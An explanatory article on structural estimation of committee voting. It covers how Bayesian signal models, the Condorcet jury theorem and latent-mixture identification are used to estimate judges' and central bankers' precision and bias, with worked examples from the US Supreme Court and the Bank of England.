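# Structural estimation of committee voting: how judges' and central bankers' votes are used to measure information and bias

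## Committee votes as uncertain answers to a yes-or-no question

Structural estimation of committee voting is a family of methods that use recorded votes to measure how well informed committee members are and how much proof each one demands before voting a given way. Economists and political scientists have applied them mainly to courts and to the committees that set interest rates. The methods rest on game-theoretic models in which a committee faces a yes-or-no question with a right answer, each member has imperfect evidence about it, and nobody ever learns the answer for certain.

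The methods address an ambiguity in every voting record, because different values and different beliefs can produce the same vote. A judge who often dissents may hold different values from her colleagues, or she may share their values and read the cases differently. A central banker who keeps voting for higher interest rates may mind inflation more than the others do, or may expect more of it. Disagreement is common. In *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014) examined 142 meetings of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee and found that at least one member voted against the majority in 64% of them. Earlier studies of the same committee had attributed such splits to preferences alone.

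Structural estimation starts from a precise model of how committee members decide. The researcher assumes that this model generated the recorded votes and looks for the parameter values that best explain them. A simple description of the voting record, such as the share of a justice's votes that went in a liberal direction, needs no such model. But the parameters of a structural model represent things such as a member's information or standard of proof, and the researcher can change the rules in the model, for example to require unanimity, and work out how the same people would vote. If the model is wrong about how members decide, the parameter estimates will be wrong too, however many votes there are.

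Iaryczower and Shum (2012), in *The Value of Information in the Court*, estimated such a model for the US Supreme Court, and Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera adapted their method to the Bank of England. Rahul Deb and Ludovic Renou remark in *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) that there is little structural empirical work on committees compared with the large theoretical literature.

For each case or meeting, the researcher knows how each member voted and some facts about the occasion and the members, such as the type of legal issue, whether the government was a party, whether the lower courts agreed, and how long a justice had served. A weather forecast can be checked the next day, but no later event settles whether the law favoured the plaintiff, so the researcher has to infer the voters' accuracy without knowing which votes were correct.

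### The model

The state, ω, is the unobserved right answer. It equals 1 if, for example, the law favours the plaintiff or the economy calls for the higher of two interest rates, and 0 otherwise. Each member votes 1 or 0. The restriction to two options is mild in these settings because a court rules for one side or the other, and Hansen and colleagues found three different votes in only seven of their 142 meetings.

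Before looking closely at the case, all members assign the same probability ρ to state 1. This is the common prior. Each member i then receives a private signal,

s = ω + ε/θ,

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and θ is the member's precision. The signal therefore clusters around 1 when the state is 1 and around 0 when the state is 0, and the higher the precision, the tighter the cluster. Given the state, the noise in one member's signal has nothing to do with the noise in another's. This is the assumption of conditional independence, and the estimators lean on it heavily.

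A private signal can come from shared information. The justices all read the same briefs, and each justice's signal represents that justice's interpretation of them. For rate-setters, Hansen and colleagues suggest that the signal could reflect private business contacts, different forecasting models, or different abilities to process the same data.

Members also differ in how they weigh the two possible mistakes. A member loses nothing from a correct decision, π from deciding 1 when the state is 0, and 1 − π from deciding 0 when the state is 1. If she puts the probability of state 1 at p after seeing her signal, her expected loss is (1 − p)π from voting 1 and p(1 − π) from voting 0. Voting 1 is at least as good when (1 − p)π ≤ p(1 − π), which simplifies to p ≥ π. So π is a standard of proof. Economists call it bias, but they don't mean it as a criticism. A juror in a criminal trial who wants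 to be 90% sure of guilt has a π of 0.9, and most people would think that proper.

What remains is to get from the signal to p. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The odds of state 1 after the signal equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable that signal is in state 1 than in state 0:

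p/(1 − p) = ρ/(1 − ρ) × φ(θ(s − 1))/φ(θs).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, which is proportional to exp(−x²/2). The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore θ²s²/2 − θ²(s − 1)²/2. The s² terms cancel, leaving θ²(s − 1/2). A signal of exactly one half, midway between the two cluster points, favors neither state. As the signal rises above one half, the odds of state 1 increase, and they increase faster for a member with high precision.

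Since p ≥ π means the same as p/(1 − p) ≥ π/(1 − π), taking logarithms of both sides gives the condition for voting 1:

ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + θ²(s − 1/2) ≥ ln(π/(1 − π)).

Solving for s yields the cutoff, the signal value above which the member votes 1:

s* = 1/2 + [ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))]/θ².

A demanding standard of proof raises the cutoff, and a prior that favours state 1 lowers it. Both effects are inversely proportional to the square of the member's precision, because a member with very good evidence decides mostly on that evidence.

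Two state-contingent vote probabilities link the cutoff s* to what a researcher can hope to measure. A member votes 1 with probability γ1 = 1 − Φ(θ(s* − 1)) when the state is 1 and with probability γ0 = 1 − Φ(θs*) when the state is 0, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The following comparison of four hypothetical members assumes an even prior.

| Precision θ | Bias π | Cutoff s* | γ1 (votes 1, state is 1) | γ0 (votes 1, state is 0) |
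|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

The two members with a bias of 0.7 have the same preferences, but the poorly informed one votes 0 most of the time even when the right answer is 1, because weak evidence is rarely enough to meet their high threshold for voting 1. An observer who looked only at her votes would think her far more biased than her colleague.

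The formula gives a cutoff of 0.42 for Justice Stephen Breyer in one class of economic cases, matching Iaryczower and Shum's result, when it uses their estimates of 2.59 for precision, 0.47 for bias and 0.61 for the prior. Notation varies between papers. In the Bank of England study, θ stands for a taste for high rates, so a large value means a low standard of proof for voting 1. Hansen, McMahon and Srisuma (2015), in *Estimating Bayesian Decision Problems with Heterogeneous Expertise*, define bias as Iaryczower and Shum do but print the threshold with the opposite sign on the bias term. The losses they state lead to the formula above.

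### Sincere voting, strategic voting and the jury theorem

The cutoff just derived describes sincere voting, in which the member votes as if her vote alone decided the matter, or as if she cared only about having voted correctly herself. Most early writing on collective judgement assumed this behaviour. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued that a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, provided that each member is right more often than not and that their errors are independent. If every member is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of nine about 98%, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. This result, the Condorcet jury theorem, is the standard argument for giving such decisions to committees.

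In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), Austen-Smith and Banks found a gap in the argument. Even when all members want the same thing, it can be irrational for a member to vote sincerely if the others do. Sincere voting therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) gives an example in which three jurors vote to convict or acquit a defendant who is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror privately sees a signal, "guilty" or "innocent", that is correct 80% of the time, and wants to convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 0.7. A juror who sees "innocent" puts that probability at 0.2, so she votes to acquit if she votes sincerely.

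Now suppose that conviction requires all three votes and that the other two jurors vote sincerely. Her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result, only when both of the others vote to convict, which they do only if both saw guilty signals. In that case the jury holds two guilty signals and one innocent one. Each guilty signal multiplies the odds of guilt by four and the innocent one divides them by four, which leaves odds of four to one, or a probability of 0.8. That is above her threshold, so she should vote to convict against her own evidence. Majority rule avoids this problem in this example, because she is pivotal only when the other two disagree. Their signals then cancel, so she should vote according to her own.

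Strategic voting means voting on the supposition that one's vote is pivotal, and so taking into account what that would imply about the others' signals. The supposition will usually be false. As Iaryczower and Shum point out, this does no harm to a member who cares about the outcome, since a vote that is not pivotal has no effect on it. In the formula, strategic voting adds one term:

s* = 1/2 + [ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) − ln(P1/P0)]/θ²,

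where P1 and P0 are the probabilities of being pivotal in state 1 and in state 0. On a court of nine a justice is pivotal when the other eight split four to four. If each of those eight votes 1 with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 0, an even split is about thirty times as likely in state 0, because colleagues so ready to vote 1 would seldom divide evenly if 1 were right. A strategic justice takes this as strong evidence for 0 and raises her cutoff. An estimate of her bias therefore depends a good deal on whether the researcher supposes that she reasons in this way.

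Strategic voting also makes the model harder to solve, because each member's cutoff depends on everyone else's. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer worked out the equilibrium for jurors with two-valued signals. They found that jurors compensate for a unanimity rule by voting to convict more readily, and that the risk of convicting an innocent defendant does not vanish even in a very large jury. In their later example, with twelve jurors who want to be 90% sure of guilt before they convict, unanimity produces more errors of both kinds than a simple majority. Deliberation weakens the result, since jurors who want the same thing can pool their evidence before they vote. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) gives conditions under which communication, or the possibility of a mistrial, makes sincere voting an equilibrium again.

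With only two possible signals, jurors in equilibrium typically have to randomise their votes. In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (1998 working paper, published in a journal in 2001), Duggan and Martinelli replaced the two signals with a continuous range. Jurors then vote according to whether their signal falls above or below a cutoff, and there is only one equilibrium in which they all follow the same strategy and respond to their evidence. Duggan and Martinelli also showed that the jury theorem holds in this model for every voting rule except unanimity.

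The empirical papers use this continuous-signal model but relax Duggan and Martinelli's assumption that all jurors have the same preferences and equally good signals, because they aim to estimate how members differ in both. Once members differ, the equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to be unique, so Iaryczower and Shum have to assume that the justices play the same one throughout the data.

### What it means for a parameter to be identified

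Researchers can estimate precision and bias from votes only if these parameters are identified. In econometrics, a parameter is identified if only one value of it is consistent with the distribution of the data, which a researcher could learn from an unlimited sample. Lewbel (2018) stresses in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many uses, that identification comes logically before estimation, because without it no method will settle on the right value as the sample grows.

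An electricity bill can illustrate identification. Suppose a household runs a refrigerator and a heater all year, and every monthly bill shows 300 units. Ten more years of such bills would not reveal how much the refrigerator uses, because 100 and 200 fit the record as well as 150 and 150. The sum of the two figures is identified, but the figures themselves are not. The bills do rule out a refrigerator that uses 400 units. The values that fit the bills form an identified set, and economists call the parameters partially identified. If the heater were instead off in July and that month's bill showed 100 units, this different kind of observation would identify both figures.

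Iaryczower and Shum acknowledge that a single judge's voting record cannot separate ideology from information. Suppose a member votes 1 in 30% of cases, all of them alike, and the researcher knows that the prior is one half. A precision of 2 with a bias of 0.84 produces that frequency, but so does a precision of 1 with a bias of 0.64, as do many other pairs along the same curve. More cases would only make the estimate of 30% more exact. Their method works because a court has several members, who vote on the same question at the same time.

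## Inferring an unseen state from how often members agree

When several members vote on the same question, the researcher can count how often each one votes 1 and how often any two or three vote the same way. Members who have some evidence about a common right answer tend to agree, because the answer shifts all their signals in the same direction. The first step of the two-step estimation uses this pattern of agreement to estimate how often the state was 1 and how often each member votes 1 in each state. The second step derives precision and bias from these probabilities.

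If the state is 1, a member votes 1 with probability γ1 and 0 with probability 1 − γ1. A compact way to write both is γ1^v(1 − γ1)^(1−v), where v is the vote. Conditional independence lets the researcher multiply these terms across members to get the probability of a whole pattern of votes. Since nobody observes the state, the last step is to average over its two values, weighted by how likely each one is:

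Pr(v) = ρ ∏ γ1^v(1 − γ1)^(1−v) + (1 − ρ) ∏ γ0^v(1 − γ0)^(1−v).

∏ means a product over the members, each of whom has her own γ1 and γ0. Statisticians call such a distribution a mixture because it combines two kinds of cases that are not labeled in the data. The table shows the mixture for three members when ρ = 0.6 and each has γ1 = 0.9 and γ0 = 0.2.

| Votes for 1 | Frequency from state 1 | Frequency from state 0 | Total frequency | Probability that the state was 1 |
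|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.4374 | 0.0032 | 0.4406 | 0.993 |
| Two (each of 3 patterns) | 0.0486 | 0.0128 | 0.0614 | 0.792 |
| One (each of 3 patterns) | 0.0054 | 0.0512 | 0.0566 | 0.095 |
| None | 0.0006 | 0.2048 | 0.2054 | 0.003 |

A researcher sees only the fourth column. The task is to work back from it to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2.

### Counting frequencies against parameters

A committee of n members can produce 2^n vote patterns. Their frequencies add up to one, so 2^n − 1 of them can vary freely. The model has 2n + 1 parameters: two vote probabilities for each member, and ρ.

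| Members | Free frequencies | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 511 | 19 |

With one or two members, the model has more unknowns than the votes can determine, however many decisions are observed. The method therefore needs at least three members.

Having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee that the parameters can be identified, because some frequencies may repeat what others already show. If three of five members vote by tossing a coin, there are 31 free frequencies and only 11 parameters, but the coin tosses reveal nothing about the state, so the other two members' parameters are no easier to identify than in a committee of two. Redundancy can also be much harder to spot. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, recall an example that Leo Goodman published in 1974,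 with four yes-or-no variables and three hidden states. The model has 14 parameters and 15 free frequencies, but the distributions it can generate fill only 13 dimensions, so a continuous range of parameter values fits each distribution equally well.

### Solving for three voters

For two states and three voters, a short calculation shows that the facts suffice. Let Δ = γ1 − γ0, the amount by which a member's chance of voting 1 rises when the state is 1. A member with Δ = 0 is equally likely to vote 1 in either state. Let μ = ργ1 + (1 − ρ)γ0, the share of all cases in which she votes 1. Her chance of voting 1 is then μ + (1 − ρ)Δ in state 1 and μ − ρΔ in state 0.

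The covariance of two members' votes is the average product of their deviations from their own μ. Within a state the votes are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. For members i and j this gives

ρ(1 − ρ)²ΔiΔj + (1 − ρ)ρ²ΔiΔj = ρ(1 − ρ)ΔiΔj.

The same step for all three members gives the third central moment, the average product of three deviations:

ρ(1 − ρ)³Δ1Δ2Δ3 − (1 − ρ)ρ³Δ1Δ2Δ3 = ρ(1 − ρ)(1 − 2ρ)Δ1Δ2Δ3.

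Three averages, three covariances and one third moment make seven facts for the seven unknowns. To solve them, square the third moment and divide by the product of the three covariances. Every Δ cancels, which leaves a ratio R that depends on ρ alone:

R = (1 − 2ρ)²/[ρ(1 − ρ)], and therefore ρ(1 − ρ) = 1/(4 + R).

In the example, each member votes 1 in 62% of cases. Any two of them both vote 1 in 0.4406 + 0.0614 = 0.502 of cases, so their covariance is 0.502 − 0.62² = 0.1176. The third moment is −0.016464. Its square divided by 0.1176³ is 1/6, so ρ(1 − ρ) = 0.24, and ρ is either 0.6 or 0.4. The choice depends on which state is labeled 1. If members vote 1 more often in state 1, the negative third moment means ρ is above one half, so ρ = 0.6. Then Δ² = 0.1176/0.24 = 0.49 and Δ = 0.7, which gives γ1 = 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.9 and γ0 = 0.62 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.2.

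This is a special case of a broader result. Hall and Zhou (2003), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Component Distributions in a Multivariate Mixture*, studied how to measure the accuracy of medical tests for diseases that no definitive test can confirm. They proved that three or more test results per patient determine everything except which group is the sick one, provided that the results are independent within each group and every pair of tests is correlated overall. Using Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables, Allman and colleagues found that three yes-or-no votes are enough for two hidden states, five for up to four, and nine for up to sixteen. These results are generic, which means that they hold for all parameter values except a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. According to *Blessing of dependence* (2022), a paper on models with several hidden variables,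 the question had eluded researchers for decades, and a 1994 proof that identifiability fails for some parameter values in models with binary responses had made the prospects look worse than they were.

Iaryczower and Shum base their first step on both theorems and on related results by Hu (2008) and by Kasahara and Shimotsu (2007). They use maximum likelihood instead of solving the moment equations, searching for the parameter values that make the recorded votes most probable. A mixture likelihood usually has several local peaks, so Hall and Zhou recommend restarting the search from different points.

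Because the calculation relies on agreement, it counts a member as mistaken when she is right and all her colleagues are wrong. Iaryczower and Shum acknowledge that their method seems to penalise "maverick" justices by assigning a low precision to those who often vote with the minority. Partly for this reason, they add characteristics of the cases and justices to the model.

### From French juries to American ones

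The method is much older than its use on the Supreme Court. The French mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson applied a simpler version to criminal juries in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837). He used the French government's published court statistics for 1825 to 1833, which covered about 7,000 accused people a year. Until 1831 a jury of twelve could convict by seven votes to five. Juries convicted 61% of the accused, and 7% of the accused were convicted by exactly that margin.

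Poisson treated the jurors as interchangeable and equally accurate in both states, so his model had only two unknowns: the probability before the trial that the accused was guilty, and the probability that a juror votes correctly. The two ratios, 61% and 7%, were just enough to estimate them. He found a prior probability of guilt of about 0.64 and a juror accuracy slightly under three quarters, which reproduce both ratios. He recognized that he could not do the same for France's police courts. They convicted about 85% of defendants, but the statistics did not separate unanimous decisions from two-to-one votes among the three judges, which left one ratio for two unknowns. Poisson used "guilty" to mean "convictable", that is, that the evidence was strong enough to justify a conviction.

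Alan Gelfand and Herbert Solomon revived the model in the 1970s. Solomon (1983), in *Jury Size and Jury Verdicts*, describes how they fitted it to the first ballots of 225 American juries, the only such data then in print. The first ballot was unanimous for guilt in 43 trials and unanimous for acquittal in 26, and only ten juries split evenly. A mixture produces two peaks like these. The estimates were 0.69 for the prior probability of guilt and 0.88 for juror accuracy. When Gelfand and Solomon let accuracy differ between guilty and innocent defendants, maximum likelihood gave accuracies of 0.86 and 0.92, with a prior of 0.70. Another fitting method gave 0.92 for both accuracies and a prior of 0.76. With 225 trials, the choice of method affected the estimates about as much as whether the defendant was guilty or innocent.

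Critics focused on the model's assumptions. Poisson's translator, Oscar Sheynin, notes that Poisson never mentioned dependence between jurors, which his contemporary Antoine Augustin Cournot tried to study. Henri Poincaré later objected that people behave like the sheep of Panurge, which follow one another into the sea in Rabelais's story. After Gelfand and Solomon's work, the legal scholar David Kaye argued in *Mathematical Models and Legal Realities* (1980) that the model's many assumptions could introduce serious errors into the probabilities calculated from it. The modern version removes one of Poisson's restrictions by letting every member have different vote probabilities, but several others remain.

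### Too few informative voters

The votes of only two members are compatible with a wide range of explanations. Without the third member in the example, we would know only that each of the other two votes 1 in 62% of cases and that their covariance is 0.1176. The true values fit these figures, but so does an even prior with γ1 = 0.963 and γ0 = 0.277 for both members, or with 0.995 and 0.245 for one and 0.934 and 0.306 for the other. Hall and Zhou showed that in general two numbers remain free, and here they are ρ and the relative size of the two members' gaps between γ1 and γ0. A third informative voter determines both. For example, an even prior is ruled out because it would make the third moment zero, and the third moment in the example is not zero.

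The third voter must be informative. If her Δ is zero, her covariances with the others and the third moment are also zero, so the ratio R is zero divided by zero.

A nearly uninformative member causes trouble in practice, although the theorems allow her. Suppose the third member votes 1 with probability 0.65 in state 1 and 0.60 in state 0. Her true covariance with each of the others is 0.0084. With 500 cases, the estimate's standard error (its typical sampling error) is about 0.01, so the estimated covariance may well be zero or negative. If just one of the three covariances is negative, the equations have no solution. On a court of nine this does little harm, because the other eight members' votes can determine ρ, and her vote probabilities then follow from her covariances with them. In a committee with only three informative members, the whole estimate becomes unreliable.

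Even with three good voters, a precise estimate requires a long record. In the original example with 150 cases, the standard error of the third moment is about 0.010, against a true value of −0.0165. An error of that size in the third moment alone would move the estimate of ρ from 0.6 to 0.54 or 0.66. Hall and Zhou found the same problem in simulations with three continuous measurements per patient. When the two groups were hard to tell apart, their estimates of the groups' proportions were poor, and doubling the sample from 500 to 1,000 hardly helped.

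Near-unanimity creates a different problem, because members make too few mistakes to estimate their error rates reliably. Suppose that γ0 is 0.02 and that 60 of 150 cases are in state 0. Each member will then cast about one mistaken vote for 1 in the whole sample. A member who casts none has an estimated γ0 of zero, and one who casts three has 0.05. These estimates are close, but an estimate of exactly zero converts to infinite precision. If every member votes 1 in every case, it is impossible to tell from the votes whether the state was always 1 or the members vote 1 regardless of it.

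### When members make the same mistakes

Conditional independence is the hardest assumption to defend, because committee members share much of their information, such as the briefs in a court case or the staff forecast at a central bank.

Suppose that a committee's members learn about the economy only from a staff forecast, which favours high rates in 60% of meetings. Each member votes for high rates with probability 0.9 when the forecast favours them and 0.2 when it does not. Given the forecast, the votes are independent, so the vote patterns have exactly the frequencies in the first table, and the estimator will return 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. But if the forecast is right 80% of the time in either state, the true γ1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the true γ0 is 0.34. The estimates measure how well the members follow the forecast, so they overstate how well the members know the right answer.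 Data from more meetings, or from more members who rely on the same forecast, would not expose the error.

The method therefore identifies whatever binary variable makes the votes independent. Agreement alone cannot show whether that variable is the correct legal or economic answer.

Votes can be dependent within a state even if members share no information beyond the state. Hall and Zhou point out that medical tests may be independent among patients in exactly the same physical condition but not among all ill patients, because some are much sicker than others. Legal cases vary in the same way. If half the cases in state 1 are so clear that everyone votes 1, and in the rest each justice independently votes 1 with probability 0.8, then γ1 is 0.9 overall, but the votes of any two justices in state 1 have a covariance of 0.01. The estimator will treat that covariance as extra information. Hall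 and Zhou also constructed models with this kind of hidden variation that cannot be identified however many tests each patient has.

One partial remedy is to describe the cases in more detail. Poisson separated crimes against property from crimes against the person, since juries acquitted 34% of the accused in the first group and 52% in the second. Iaryczower and Shum let ρ depend on the recorded facts about each case, and let the vote probabilities depend on those facts and on facts about the justice. Votes then need to be independent only among cases that look alike on these measures.

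A member with imprecise signals should react more to a change in the prior than a member with precise ones, but Iaryczower and Shum's first step did not allow for that difference. In 2015 Hansen and colleagues simulated a nine-member committee making 150 decisions, with two groups of members who differed in skill and bias. When the groups' noise levels (the inverse of precision) were 0.6 apart, the original specification misstated the difference in noise by 87% and the difference in bias, measured as the odds (1 − π)/π, by 47%. Adding terms that let members react differently to the same case reduced both errors to about 3%. On the Supreme Court data, the same change cut the variance of the bias measure across justices in civil rights and similar cases to about an eighth of its previous value, so some of the apparent ideological spread on the Court came from the specification of the first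 step.

The other remedy is to look for members who depend on one another and treat them as a group. Under conditional independence, for any four members, the covariance of 1 and 2 times that of 3 and 4 must equal the covariance of 1 and 3 times that of 2 and 4, since both products are ρ²(1 − ρ)²Δ1Δ2Δ3Δ4. Two justices who influence each other will usually violate this equality. *Nonparametric inference in multivariate mixtures* (Hall, Neeman and colleagues, 2005) extended the theory to variables that are independent only between blocks. A court of three such blocks of three justices would have 43 parameters against 511 frequencies, and by the results of Allman and colleagues it would still be generically identified. But the researcher would have to know which justices belong to which block. An influence that reaches all nine justices, such as a persuasive but mistaken brief or a discussion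 before the vote, leaves no independent blocks.

### Deciding which state is which

In the worked example, ρ = 0.6 with vote probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 fits the record exactly as well as ρ = 0.4 with 0.2 and 0.9. Swapping the names of the two states doesn't change any of the frequencies, a problem statisticians call label switching.

Poisson found this ambiguity in his jury equations. A prior probability of guilt of 2/3 with a juror accuracy of 3/4 gives the same conviction rate as a prior of 1/3 with an accuracy of 1/4. He chose the first solution for ordinary courts, because he thought it unreasonable to suppose that they usually judged against common sense. For the revolutionary tribunals of the 1790s, he thought the second solution was right, since passion had governed their verdicts. Both solutions fit the conviction rates equally well, so he relied on what he knew of the history.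 Gelfand and Solomon also chose the first kind of solution, by restricting both the prior and the accuracy to values above one half.

Iaryczower and Shum need a weaker restriction, that γ1 is at least γ0 for every justice. It follows from their model, in which a justice votes 1 when her signal is high and high signals are more common in state 1. A strongly biased justice can satisfy it and still be wrong most of the time in one of the states.

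Applying the restriction to a single member is enough to fix the labels, because switching them reverses the sign of every Δ. For the other members, the restriction is a prediction that can be tested against the votes. If two members are both more likely to vote 1 in state 1 than in state 0, their votes must have a positive covariance. Iaryczower and Shum build the restriction into the formula they estimate, so that γ1 lies between γ0 and 1 for any values of the coefficients. This keeps the search away from the mirror solution. It also means that a justice who systematically voted against the others would receive a γ1 close to her γ0 and would look uninformed.

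### One equilibrium throughout the sample

The remaining assumption is that the justices play the same equilibrium in every comparable case. This matters only under strategic voting, which may have several equilibria. To keep the cases comparable, Iaryczower and Shum use only those in which all nine justices voted, because a justice's equilibrium cutoff changes when the group of voters changes.

Suppose instead that the justices play a lenient equilibrium in half the cases, with γ1 = 0.95 and γ0 = 0.40, and a strict one in the other half, with γ1 = 0.70 and γ0 = 0.10. The state is 1 half the time. Averaged over the two equilibria, γ1 is 0.825 and γ0 is 0.25. If votes were independent within each state, these averages would imply a covariance of 0.083 between any two justices' votes. But the justices become lenient or strict together, so the actual covariance is 0.102, nearly a quarter higher.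 As with the staff forecast, the method attributes the excess to the state.

Economists who study competition between firms sometimes allow the equilibrium to vary from one observation to the next and accept that their models are then only partially identified. Iaryczower and Shum judged this hard to do for a court, since each case would then have two hidden variables, the state and the equilibrium. Two states and two equilibria make four kinds of case, and by the theorem of Allman and colleagues, nine votes are generically enough to estimate how often each kind occurs and the vote probabilities within it. The difficulty is that the votes alone would not show which of the four kinds have the same right answer.

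## Recovering each member's precision and bias

The first step of the estimation gives the prior ρ and two vote probabilities for each member, γ1 and γ0. The second step turns each member's pair into a precision, a cutoff and a bias. It needs no new data, because the researcher only has to invert the model's equations linking these quantities.

In the model, γ1 = 1 − Φ(θ(s* − 1)) and γ0 = 1 − Φ(θs*). The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, starts from a probability and gives the value below which a standard normal variable falls that often. For example, such a variable falls below 1.28 about 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. By symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. Applying the inverse to both vote probabilities gives

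Φ⁻¹(γ1) = θ(1 − s*) and Φ⁻¹(γ0) = −θs*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the cutoff, and dividing then recovers it:

θ = Φ⁻¹(γ1) − Φ⁻¹(γ0) and s* = −Φ⁻¹(γ0)/θ.

A member who votes 1 equally often in both states has a precision of zero, and precision grows as the two probabilities move apart. Bias comes last. Rearranging the formula for the sincere cutoff gives

ln(π/(1 − π)) = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + θ²(s* − 1/2).

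If a member makes both kinds of mistake equally often, her cutoff is one half, the last term vanishes, and π equals ρ. Equal error rates therefore indicate neutrality only when the prior is even. Any uncertainty about ρ also carries over directly to π.

### Justice Breyer in economics cases

Iaryczower and Shum report estimates for the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2004. One set covers economics cases between private parties in which the lower courts agreed and the question was how to interpret a federal statute. State 1 means that the law favours the plaintiff, their word for the party that brought the appeal. The prior is 0.610, and Justice Stephen Breyer's vote probabilities are γ1 = 0.934 and γ0 = 0.140.

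Breyer's precision is Φ⁻¹(0.934) − Φ⁻¹(0.140) = 1.506 + 1.080, or about 2.59, and his cutoff is 1.080/2.59, or about 0.418. A signal of 0.418 is below one half, so it slightly favours the defendant, multiplying the odds of state 1 by 0.58. The prior odds are 0.610/0.390 = 1.56, so the posterior odds are 0.90, which is a probability of 0.474. Breyer votes for the plaintiff whenever his probability of state 1 is at least that high, so 0.474 is his bias under sincere voting. The published figure is 0.473, and the difference comes from rounding.

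Breyer wrongly votes for the plaintiff about twice as often as he wrongly votes for the defendant, but his estimated bias is almost neutral because a prior that favours plaintiffs accounts for most of the imbalance. The standard error of this estimate is 0.045, so the data are compatible with a mild bias toward either side.

### The same votes under strategic voting

Under strategic voting, the calculation also needs the pivot ratio, P1/P0, which is the probability that Breyer's eight colleagues split evenly in state 1 divided by the same probability in state 0. They can split four to four in 70 ways. For each way, the researcher multiplies the chance that those four colleagues vote 1 by the chance that the other four vote 0, then adds the 70 products. With the published vote probabilities, an even split has a probability of 0.0096 in state 1 and 0.0134 in state 0. The ratio is 0.71, so being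 pivotal is mild evidence for the defendant. Multiplying the odds of 0.90 by 0.71 gives 0.64, which corresponds to a bias of 0.391, the published value. Using the eight colleagues' average vote probabilities, 0.875 in state 1 and 0.137 in state 0, gives a similar ratio of 0.74 and a bias of 0.40.

Iaryczower and Shum also give a shorter formula for the pivot term, which uses the justice's own vote probabilities in place of her colleagues'. It is correct only if all nine justices are alike. For Breyer it would produce a bias of 0.06.

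In two-step estimation, the first step estimates how a member's colleagues vote, so the researcher can compute the pivot ratio without solving for an equilibrium. Solving the strategic model directly would require finding nine interdependent cutoffs for every case and every trial value of the parameters.

Breyer's votes fit a model of sincere voting with a bias of 0.47 and a model of strategic voting with a bias of 0.39 equally well. The probability of any pattern of votes depends only on ρ and the vote probabilities, and for any values of these, each model has exactly one bias that reproduces them. More cases of the same kind would narrow both estimates but would not help choose between the models. Precision is the same in both models, because its formula does not depend on whether justices vote sincerely or strategically. The estimated chance that the court errs under its present rule is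 also the same in both.

The gap between the two estimates of bias can be large. For Justice Anthony Kennedy in basic rights cases, which include civil rights, free speech and privacy, bias is 0.517 under sincere voting, which is roughly neutral, and 0.176 under strategic voting. On average, his colleagues in these cases vote for the plaintiff 20% of the time when the law favours the defendant, and for the defendant 12% of the time when it favours the plaintiff. An even split among them is therefore five times as likely when the law favours the defendant. If Kennedy votes strategically, he takes this into account and still votes for plaintiffs as often as he does, so he must be willing to rule for a plaintiff who has less than one chance in five of being right.

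In these cases, the nine justices' estimated biases lie between 0.45 and 0.52 under sincere voting and between 0.16 and 0.18 under strategic voting, with Justice Antonin Scalia's the lowest in both. The choice of model changes the level of bias more than the order of the justices. At the Bank of England, it determines whether executive members and outside appointees differ much. Assuming sincere voting, Hansen and colleagues estimated a bias against high rates of 0.35 for members who held executive posts at the Bank and 0.66 for outside appointees. Under strategic voting, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

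The strategic estimates are also more fragile, because they depend on the probability of close splits. With the values for economics cases, the model predicts that the nine justices will divide 5–4 or 6–3 about 9% of the time, but Iaryczower and Shum count such splits in 34% of the economics cases decided since 1953. Part of the gap must come from pooling different kinds of cases and different courts. But if justices tend to make the same mistakes, the true odds of an even split could be far from the calculated ones, and the strategic estimates of bias would be wrong even if every justice did vote strategically.

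### Evidence on which model holds

Votes can separate the two models only if the voting rule or the membership changes while the members' own biases stay the same.

Only strategic voters change how they vote when the number of votes needed to win changes. If Breyer's court needed all nine votes to rule for a plaintiff, sincere justices would vote as before, and the court would turn away 68% of plaintiffs who had the law on their side, compared with 0.2% under majority rule. A strategic justice would reason that her vote matters only if the other eight have all voted for the plaintiff. At their present vote probabilities, that is about three million times as likely in state 1 as in state 0. She would therefore vote for the plaintiff on almost any signal, so all the justices would have to lower their present cutoffs.

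Iaryczower, Lewis and Shum (2013), in *To elect or to appoint?*, ran this kind of simulation for criminal cases in US state supreme courts, with unanimity required to overturn a lower court. With sincere voting, courts of elected justices would wrongly uphold 43.6% of the decisions they should overturn. With strategic voting, the main effect would be that they wrongly overturned decisions more often, in 2.8% of cases. These are predictions from the estimated parameters, and no court in the data actually switched to unanimity.

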